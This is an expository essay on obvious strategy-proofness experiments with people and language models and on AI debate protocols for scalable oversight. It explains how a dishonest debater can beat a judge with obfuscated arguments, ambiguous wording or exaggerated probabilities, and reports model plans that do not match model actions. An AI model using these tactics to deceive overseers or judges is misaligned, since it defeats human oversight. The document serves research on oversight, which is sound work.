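The small rise under serial dictatorship is not statistically significant, although subjects received objects they liked better. Under top trading cycles, the gain is significant in both rows, including the one where no OSP version is possible. The OSP versions raised honest play further, but subjects received no better objects than under pick-an-object. So many of the remaining mistakes under pick-an-object were probably harmless, such as passing over an object that the mechanism would have given to someone else.

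### What a clock adds to an auction

Li's subjects also bid much more honestly in ascending auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. He attributed this to obvious strategy-proofness, but the two formats differ in other ways. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated his comparison in Berlin and added intermediate formats so that they could change one feature at a time.

In the first intermediate format, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise. They could no longer act, and each student dropped out automatically when the price reached her bid, so this was still a sealed second-price auction with a different display. In another format, students bid live on the clock but could not see when rivals dropped out. Live bidding makes the auction obviously strategy-proof (OSP). The full ascending auction also showed how many rivals remained. That information does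 not affect the best strategy, because each student already knew what the prize was worth to her.

After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement from the sealed auction to the full ascending auction. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40 percent, and live bidding for the other 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. The passive clock also largely prevented the habit of overbidding. In every format with a clock, fewer than 20 percent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1.

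Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback, rather than by looking for it or simply seeing it, however obvious it is in theory. They also conclude that the way a mechanism presents the feedback affects how quickly people learn. Zhang proposes instead that a clock leads people to compare each bid with the next one up, the comparison his local improvement criterion relies on. The passive clock experiment cannot settle this disagreement. Students submitted their first bids before they had seen a clock, so both accounts predict the delay of about one round that the experiment found.

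Li's explanation fits the results better in the first round, before anyone had received feedback. Students who bid live on a clock missed their values by €6 to €10 on average, compared with €12 to €15 in the sealed formats. But this may be because they were more familiar with ascending auctions. The experiment therefore also included unfamiliar versions of each format, in which the winner had to clear a random mark-up. The OSP formats had no advantage in these versions, even at the start. This test is not decisive, because the students had already played ten ordinary auctions by then.

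The effect of seeing rivals drop out has no accepted explanation. An exploratory analysis found that students bid more honestly after a round in which a rival had dropped out within €2 of their own value, but only if they had been bidding live in that round. Kagel and Levin (2009) had found a similar effect of dropout information in auctions of several identical items.

If the improvement depends on feedback, it may not carry over to oversight. A student who overbids and wins sees her loss at the end of the round, but someone supervising an AI system on a task she cannot check may never learn that she made the wrong choice.

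### Explaining the rules

An organiser who cannot change the order of moves can still change how she describes them. *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* proposes a way to describe any strategy-proof mechanism. Each participant learns that other people's reports determine which results are open to her, and that the mechanism then gives her the best of these according to her own report.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) tested what they call menu descriptions, which are based on the same idea. In the menu description of the second-price auction, a bidder is told that her rivals' bids fix a price and that her own bid determines only whether she buys at that price. Zhang reports that with five bidders, this description made no difference to how honestly people bid. A menu description did help in median voting, where everyone names a number and the middle one wins. For example, if the other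 two voters name 20 and 60, the third can get any number from 20 to 60 by naming it, but no number outside that range.

The form of the answer may explain the difference. In median voting, the menu consists of numbers, so the voter only has to name her favourite. In the auction, the menu has two options, buying and not buying, but the bidder has to respond with a price. Zhang makes the related point that the description does not lead the bidder to compare one of her bids with another. The absence of an effect could have other causes, so it is weaker evidence for his theory than the passive clock.

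Better understanding does not always lead to better play. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a later experiment in which a menu description of deferred acceptance significantly improved participants' scores on questions about why honesty is safe, but had a modest average effect on their behaviour.

### Mistakes that add up over several moves

An OSP procedure may require several decisions where the original required one, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested such a procedure in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*. Two subjects divided 20 units, such as hours of tutoring, and each lost one point for every unit she received above or below her ideal amount.

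The intended division follows the uniform rule. If both ideals are at most 10, or both are at least 10, each subject gets 10. Otherwise, the subject whose ideal is closer to 10 gets exactly that ideal, and the other gets the rest. For instance, ideals of 17 and 5 lead to a division of 15 and 5. Reporting one's ideal honestly is a dominant strategy.

Brown and colleagues compared four ways of carrying out this rule, with 160 subjects who each played one version for 12 rounds:

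- In the direct version, both subjects reported an ideal at the same time, without seeing each other's report.
- In the OSP version, the division started at 10 each. Subjects first chose whether to ask for one unit more, one unit less or no change. If one wanted more and the other less, the division kept moving by one unit at a time until either of them stopped it.
- In the turn-taking version, one subject reported first and the other saw her report before choosing.
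- In the feedback version, both reported at the same time but could watch each other's current choice and the resulting payoffs. Only their choices at the end of the period counted.

The direct version produced the intended division in 49 percent of cases and the OSP version in 44 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Taking turns raised the rate to 54 percent, and feedback raised it to 74 percent. The OSP sessions took place in 2021 and the others in 2017, so differences between the groups of subjects may have affected the comparison.

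The OSP version looks much better when judged one move at a time. About 68 percent of moves were consistent with the dominant strategy, while only 35 percent of reports in the direct version were honest. But some pairs needed many correct moves in a row. For example, subjects with ideals of 4 and 16 had to choose the right direction, continue five times and then stop. Across all pairs, subjects chose the right direction 57 percent of the time, continued correctly 95 percent of the time, and stopped at their ideal 61 percent of the time.

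These rates can be combined to estimate how often that pair should succeed. Both subjects have to start in the right direction and continue correctly five times, but only one has to stop at the end. If every move were independent, the chance of success would be

0.57² × 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.39²) ≈ 0.16.

The actual rate was 20 percent. Subjects also rarely recovered from mistakes. When the division was moving away from a subject's ideal after the first move, she stopped it only 28 percent of the time.

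Mistakes matter less in the direct version because a wrong report often doesn't change the division. For example, if the ideals are 13 and 3 and the first subject reports 13, the second gets 7 for any report from 0 to 7. In rounds where the intended division was 10 each, even random reports would have produced it 55 percent of the time. Some of the direct version's success is therefore weak evidence that subjects understood the rules.

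Feedback probably helped because a subject could see which reports did well against her partner's current choice and, as that choice changed, that her honest report was always among the best. In 73 percent of cases, the honest report was the only one that had been best against every partner choice she had seen. Subjects in this version gave a best reply to their partner's final report 88 percent of the time.

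In the turn-taking version, the second subject knew her partner's final report and could see her own payoffs on the screen, but about one in seven second subjects still failed to choose the best option. Neither explanation from the matching studies can account for these errors, because these subjects had no hidden moves to reason about and no uncertain outcome to hope for.

An oversight protocol that replaces one hard judgment with many easy ones faces a similar problem if every answer matters. A person who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets ten in a row right only 60 percent of the time. The harm to the protocol depends on whether a single wrong answer can change the result and whether anyone can correct it later.

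### Language models as participants

Developers can also have a language model play the human's part in an oversight protocol, such as judging a debate. Zhu and colleagues tested whether simpler mechanisms help language models too. They chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, released in 2024 and early 2025, because these models could follow the tasks but still made enough mistakes to study.

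In the auctions, three copies of a model bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them. In sealed second-price auctions, all four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high. The average shortfall ranged from $0.50 for Claude to $5.30 for Gemma. An ascending clock reduced the shortfall for every model, and Gemma's fell to $0.30. The clock did not show when rivals dropped out, so the improvement cannot have come from that information, which helped the students in Berlin.

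In the matching task, four copies of a model ranked four schools under deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues also built an OSP version that asked yes-or-no questions about one school at a time. Claude got 8.2 percent of its answers wrong, Gemma got 1.4 percent wrong, and the other two models made no mistakes. These rates can't be compared with error rates for full rankings, so they don't show whether the OSP version helped.

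Other experiments kept the sealed bid or full ranking and added text to the prompt. The table shows averages across the four models. The auction column gives the average distance between a bid and the honest bid, and the matching column gives the share of school pairs that the model put in the wrong order. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Added text | Auction | Matching |
|---|---|---|
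| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| An outline of the possible results | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| An instruction to consider the worst case | $3.07 | – |
| An instruction to predict what others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| An instruction to consider what others expect | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| An instruction to plan for one rejection | – | 7.8% |
| An instruction to act as a risk-averse bidder | $4.71 | – |

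The two texts that helped most gave the model useful facts about the rules. In the auction, for example, the safety statement explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what she pays. Most of the texts that made play worse told the model to think about something irrelevant to the best strategy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that planning for a rejection gives a model reasons to second-guess its honest ranking when it doesn't realise that honesty is safe. The evidence for the two improvements in the auction is inconclusive. Both were significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts in the study.

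Each model also wrote a short plan before bidding. When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount, so the mistake was usually already in the plan. The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which would make sense if the winner paid her own bid.

The prompts that improved the models' bids did not lead them to show more understanding in their plans. The models bid better after reading why honesty is safe, but none of the 600 plans that Zhu and colleagues checked repeated the reason. Telling the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent, but did not detectably improve bids.

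The experiment does not show why the models' choices and explanations did not match, because it recorded what the models wrote and did but not the computation in between. Perhaps a model can use a fact from its prompt without repeating it in a plan of about seventy words. The scoring also relied mainly on keywords, which can miss an idea put in other words, but a check by another language model also found few explanations of why honesty is safe. In the clock auction, a model could do well by following a simple rule, and Claude left at nearly the right price whether or not its plan stated the rule. A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it is playing its part in a protocol correctly.

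Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the ordinary sealed auction, these models' bids differed from honest bids by only $0.03 on average, which left little to improve. Many of the models' plans included a formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

One change of wording, a menu description like the one that had made no difference to human bidders, still caused large errors. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly its value, but with this description its average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best bid for an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the bidder's value, or $20 for a value of $30. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid honestly.

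## What debate requires of its debaters and its judge

Researchers have changed the rules of debate several times since 2018, mainly because the earlier rules required the honest debater to do more than a real AI system could. Each change also altered what the judge has to answer and how strong the case for honesty is.

### The original game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater should stay with one line of argument. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. If Alice defends Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge can't end it just because she feels sure, since she may not yet have heard an important fact, such as that her passport won't arrive in time for a trip to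 Bali.

The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge cannot count them all, but she can add, and she can tell whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 95 up to 500, which is right, and 74 above it, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. If Alice says 777 is prime, the judge finds that it is 3 × 259, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 168 at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

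Irving and colleagues prove that a debate of this kind can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The judge only has to make quick checks. But the proof assumes optimal play, so Bob must always know which half contains the error. In the example, he needs the true count for each half, and finding those counts is about as hard as solving the original problem. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

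The judge's checks may also be harder with real questions. In a dispute over a long proof, she might have to say whether a conclusion follows from three statements full of terms she doesn't know. She also has to judge debates on questions that nobody can settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues want her to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the question is too hard. Otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody knows the answer.

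### Obfuscated arguments

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

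Free conversation did not work, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's. The next round covers only one disputed objection. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

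The dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words. In one argument, "the iceberg" meant the ice together with its air bubble in one step and the ice alone in the next. Each step was true on one reading, but no single reading made the whole argument work. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would help defend it. Developers can easily copy an AI system, but for human debaters the team proposed substituting a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

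These rules left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a small flaw, and neither debater knows where the flaw is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but she can't win without finding the flaw.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into two claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none above X. At least one of these is false. If an honest debater could reliably identify a false one, they could factor the number.

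The same trick works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, because F is false. He can then split each claim in a similar way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of statements and leaves exactly one false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 statements. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

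A judge could dismiss the argument about RSA-2048 because it looks so different from an honest one. The difference was much harder to see in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and could also fail at any of many steps. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

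They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. But the project had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so how often the tactic would defeat a skilled opponent is unclear.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes Alice write out every step that leads to her answer. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can check the argument in about the time Alice took to produce it, so she can't hide a flaw in claims that neither has examined. If the judge's answers are fixed and correct, the honest debater always wins.

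People don't always give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to leave out badly flawed studies. She says there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a certain study clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, a group of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent. This version accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The majority result of 101 independent runs would be right at least 97 percent of the time. The guarantee also requires that small changes in the raters' answers do not change the final result much.

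An honest Alice has to predict how people would answer at each step, because they actually answer at only a few. She also needs an argument short enough to write down in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that she may not have one, because an AI system can reach an answer in a few steps of its own while an argument that a person could check is far too long for the system to produce.

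*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. A single system proves its answer to the judge, which works if the result would still hold when a small share of the judge's answers were wrong, or if her answers follow a suitable algebraic pattern. Human judgment is unlikely to follow such a pattern, so in practice the method would probably depend on the first condition.

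### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks down that claim in the same way. A human answers the last question.

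Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into two parts that both have to be true. If Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance and treats them as independent, he has implied an 81 percent chance for the original claim. On average, Alice earns points in proportion to the gap of 51 percentage points. In the last round, the human's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. The points at stake grow from round to round, so an honest Alice still comes out ahead even if she catches Bob only late in the debate.

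Alice gains very little from an obfuscated argument. Suppose she splits a false claim into five parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each part an 80 percent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is only 20 points too low. If she splits that part in the same way, the next gap is at most about 4 points.

In general, Bob's task is harder than it sounds in this example, because the right estimates depend on what Alice does. The proof constructs Bob after fixing Alice's strategy, by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever she could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because it requires the true answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists and that he wouldn't need much more computing power than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into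 only a few parts. Training still has to find Bob's strategy, which may have to change if Alice changes hers.

The guarantee that honesty wins is therefore weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. It also holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still reward the wrong answer to some of them.

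Alice's argument also has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. A correct mathematical proof can fail this requirement, because one wrong step would ruin it. Bob's protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, so without it the protocol may reject true claims but doesn't become unsafe. The original paper's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

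### Limiting how much one error can matter

The three researchers who found and fixed that error also designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, set it out in four steps. (This is Jiawei Li, not the economist who defined obvious strategy-proofness.)

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed in advance how the smaller answers combine, and Alice loses if hers don't support her main answer.
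2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. If the sensitivity is above a set limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human answers the last claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking a bad one. The same chance holds for any large number of papers if Alice counts two thirds of them, because at least one sixth of the total must then be bad. After ten independent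 picks, Bob has about a 95 percent chance of having found at least one bad paper.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so a random pick from them might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses without anyone reading a paper.

To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each smaller claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of at least zero. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper has a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. A proof with 20 steps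 that must all be right has a sensitivity of 20. If Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

If the limit is ρ and there are *d* rounds, each run catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95 percent chance of catching the lie. If Alice split every claim into 99 parts, there would be about 970,000 claims to check. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better for such arguments if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and recording the answers.

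They describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice whenever she can support the true answer with an argument within the limit, because she then wins whatever Bob does. If she can't, she may gain by exaggerating. Suppose that exactly 50 papers support the claim and she has no better argument. She loses if she says 50, but if she says 66, Bob has only a 16 in 66 chance of picking a bad paper, so in a single run she avoids being caught about three times in four. She might prefer to say that the evidence is too close to call, which Irving and colleagues would have allowed, but this protocol doesn't let her.

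Choosing at random guarantees Bob a minimum chance of success, but it isn't a dominant strategy, because he would do better to pick the bad paper if he knew which one it was. Repetition makes the difference small, since random choice then almost always catches the lie too. But if Alice loses the whole debate after one failed run, the judge must never wrongly reject a true claim.

### Testing the debaters for obvious dominance

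None of these papers covers obvious strategy-proofness, so the argument below is an inference from the economists' definition, not a published result. That definition requires a strategy's worst result to be at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

Suppose a debater gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Honesty is obviously dominant when its worst result is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. With these payoffs, that is true only if honesty guarantees a win or if no departure can win.

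In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, honest play is obviously dominant for both debaters if the judge never errs. If Alice writes out a correct argument, she wins whichever step Bob disputes. If she includes a false step, Bob is certain to win by naming it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is obviously dominant for Alice if she has an argument within the limit. Bob's random choice is not obviously dominant, since it may miss the false claim while a different choice might hit it. In prover-estimator debate, the proof gives Bob a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, but no dominant strategy, let alone an obviously dominant one.

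This changes if the judge might make a mistake, however rarely. An honest debater could then lose and a liar could win. The definition ignores how likely these results are, so the worst result of honesty is 0 and the best result of lying is 1.

That standard is too strict for AI debaters. Training adjusts them according to how often they win, so they could learn to be honest from a judge who is usually right, even if they never recognise honesty as the dominant strategy. The test was designed for people and is more informative about human debaters, who might reasonably doubt that honesty will win when they know the judge can be fooled.

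In another respect the test is too lenient. In the debate about RSA-2048, if the judge never errs, the honest debater has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to dispute the range that contains a factor. She can't follow it because she doesn't know any factor. The definition doesn't account for this difficulty, just as it doesn't account for the difficulty of chess. An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument likewise has the right incentive and knows what kind of move would win, but can't find it.

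### Testing the judge

Applying the same test to the judge requires knowing what she gains from her verdict, which the proofs don't specify. The table compares four ways an organiser might pay her.

| Pay | Worst result of a careful, honest verdict | Best result of departing from it | Obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if correct, and she can't see the truth | $0 | $10 | No |
| $10 if correct, and she can check the claim herself | $10 | $0 | Yes |
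| $10 for any verdict, and careful reading costs her nothing | $10 | $10 | Yes, but so is tossing a coin |
| $10 for any verdict, and careful reading costs her $2 of effort | $8 | $10 | No |

A bonus for correct verdicts gives the judge a reason to try. But when she can't see the truth, even if she is 95 percent sure, she might earn nothing by ruling for the side she believes and $10 by ruling for the other. Honesty becomes obviously dominant only when she can settle the question herself, as she can with whether 777 is prime. Splitting a question into small claims therefore makes the judge's choice simpler and the debaters' lies easier to catch. The organiser also has to know the right answer to pay the bonus, and nobody knows the answers to most of the questions that debate is meant for.

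Flat pay gives the judge no reason to misreport her verdict, but only because she earns the same whatever she decides. She therefore also has no reason to read the debate, and if reading takes effort, she does better by choosing a verdict at random.

### Which verdict the judge should give

Debate researchers also disagree about how even a careful, well-meaning judge should decide. She could rule for the side that seems right after hearing both, or she could follow a stricter rule under which a debater caught in a false statement loses, whatever she thinks about the original question.

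Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater whom the judge catches lying or misleading therefore loses, and any claim that both debaters accept counts as true. Irving and colleagues had similarly suggested that the judge should punish misleading behaviour exposed by the opponent, even if the debate leaves the original question open.

The debate about primes shows why a strict rule might be necessary. By the end, the judge has established only that 777 is not prime. That is almost no evidence about whether there are 168 or 169 primes up to 1,000, since Bob may have made mistakes too. If she rules for whichever total seems more likely, Alice may lose nothing by being caught. Under the strict rule the last check decides the debate, so Alice has a reason to get every count right and Bob has a reason to look for errors.

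A judge who goes by her own opinion also has to decide how far to trust the debaters. If training has gone well, the first debater nearly always gives the right answer. A judge who has noticed this may dismiss a false statement as a slip, which removes the penalty that kept the first debater honest. A judge who trusts neither debater can't accept any count she hasn't checked, so a short debate can't persuade her of anything large.

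There is also a good case for letting the judge rule for the side that seems right. People find this natural, and it doesn't require them to assume that someone is honest when both debaters may be lying. It also prevents a small mistake from deciding the debate, whereas under the strict rule a debater with the right total could lose for misstating one count. If the organiser assigns the two sides at random, the judge has no reason to favour either, which largely removes the problem of trusting the first debater.

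Barnes and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter how the judge treats two liars. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, debaters who play optimally will be honest, and the judge will never have to choose between two liars. This argument is reasonable for fully trained debaters, but early in training both debaters may often say false things, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out how the assumption would affect training.

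The strict rule also made obfuscated arguments more dangerous. If Bob can't point to a flaw, the judge has to accept Alice's argument, so Alice can win with one that is too large for anyone to check. A judge who could use her own opinion might stay suspicious, but she might also reject long honest arguments. As a partial compromise, the team's rules tell the judge to infer that a claim would probably survive a challenge if neither debater wants to dispute it, but only if rounds remain.

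A verdict that only names a winner can reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. An honest debater says 98 percent and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater looks more accurate whenever the claim is true, so he wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored each debater on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of naming a winner. The dishonest debater then gains a little when the claim is true but loses much more when it is false.

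Under any rule, the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. Theorems about debate generally assume they already know this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge in advance and learn only from her verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposed debaters can't learn to give correct answers, while debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Debaters can therefore fail to learn honesty even when the rule makes it the winning strategy, though these cases don't show how common the problem would be with real judges.

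The protocol of Li and colleagues avoids much of this dispute because the judge no longer decides who debated better. She says only whether the last small claim is true, and the rules turn her answer into a win or a loss. She can therefore give her honest opinion while the debaters still face a strict rule. Judging one small claim is much easier than weighing a whole debate, but one wrong answer can now decide the result of a run.

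## What happens to the guarantee when human checks go wrong

Theorems about debate usually define the right answer as whatever follows from the human judge's answers, whether or not those answers are accurate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, the last small claim is true if the human oracle says it is, and the truth of every larger claim depends on claims like that one. If people always overlook a certain kind of crack in bicycle frames, a frame with that crack counts as sound under the theorem's definition.

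The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with human judgment. A guarantee about the truth also needs an assumption about how often people are wrong, and on which questions. Occasional slips and systematic errors, both of which came up in Dana's auction, need different assumptions.

### How few judgments a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate and its input a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a computation with a million simple steps, each of which combines two earlier results by a rule such as "true if both are true". As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob disputes one. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits when there are a million steps. She then reads three more bits, which are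 Alice's result for the step and the two results it depends on, and checks the rule. She reads 23 bits in total, and a computation twice as long would add only one more.

No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read would lower that minimum by about three at most.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if some steps were human value judgments. A judge who read each bit correctly 99 percent of the time would get all 23 right only 79 percent of the time. Few people would misread "step 48,213", and an experimenter could easily measure how often they do. A mistake in the final check is a greater risk, because the judge makes only one such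 check and it decides the debate.

### Random mistakes over a series of checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the human's mistakes in its theorem. The protocol has one AI system and no opposing debater. In the paper's main example, the system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example, that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. She draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the check fails, she rejects the schedule; otherwise, she has a little more evidence and draws again. She accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if she runs out of time.

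The guarantee depends on two bounds for each check:

- The false-pass bound *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the human carries out correctly, whatever the system says. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, *q* is 0.99.
- The execution bound *c* is the lowest probability that the human carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every check the human gets wrong lets a false claim pass. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by *q̄*. If the organiser will tolerate a probability δ of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ.

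Zhang and colleagues prove that she then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, no matter how the system adapts its answers. They also prove a completeness result, which says that if acceptance takes *n* passed checks and an honest system always answers adequately, she accepts a true claim with probability at least *c*ⁿ. Neither result requires her mistakes to be independent, but the bounds have to hold at every point in the conversation.

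Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.5, allowing for human mistakes. Seven checks reduce the chance of accepting it to at most 0.8 percent. If the human is right 98 percent of the time on each check, a true claim survives all seven with probability 0.87. At 95 percent, this falls to 0.70. If 0.5 is instead the bound for a human who makes no mistakes, a false claim can pass each check with probability 0.525 at 95 percent accuracy. It then takes eight checks to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim below 1 percent, and a true claim survives all eight with probability 0.66.

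An organiser who wants to accept at most 1 percent of false claims and reject at most 10 percent of true ones may find that no number of checks meets both limits. With a bound of 0.5, she needs at least seven checks to meet the first limit. But at 98 percent accuracy, running more than five raises the risk of rejecting a true claim above 10 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, seven to ten checks meet both limits.

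The schedule itself is much harder to check because, as with the 20-step proof in the last section, random checks rarely find a single fatal flaw. With 100 requirements, an accuracy of 90 percent and a target of 5 percent, the organiser needs 332 passed checks in a row, and a true claim would almost never pass that many. Checks she chooses on suspicion don't help her reach the threshold, because the system's answers can influence what she suspects. If only one check in five is random, she needs 1,663 passed checks in a row.

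### When small checks beat one large check

Several small checks can meet both targets when one large check can't. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a claim that one 20-by-20 table of numbers is the product of two others. The large check is to recompute the whole product. A wrong product can pass this check only if the human makes a mistake, so the bound on false acceptance is the probability of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues assume an accuracy of 93.8 percent, so the bound is 6.2 percent, which is above a target of 5 percent.

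In the small check, a person adds up a random selection of the table's columns and compares the total with what it should be. A wrong product passes at most half the time. If each check is about 99 percent accurate, five checks reduce the bound on false acceptance to 3.3 percent. The probability of accepting a true claim is then at least 91 percent, which meets a target of 90 percent.

The small checks work because the chances of letting a false claim through multiply. But a true claim must pass every check, so the human must be more reliable on each small check (98.9 percent) than on the large one (95 percent). Splitting the work therefore helps only if it makes each check much easier. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the subjects who divided 20 units did no better with a series of easy moves than with one harder report. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed difficulty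 of the large check. If the large check were half as difficult, the human would do it correctly 96.6 percent of the time, which would also meet both targets.

The false-pass bound often follows from the task, for example when the task is a random draw from a complete list. The execution bound is much harder to establish. An average success rate is not enough, because the bound has to hold even when a system gives accurate answers but arranges them to make the check confusing. Experimenters could ask skilled opponents to confuse people this way, but they would learn only about the tactics those opponents tried.

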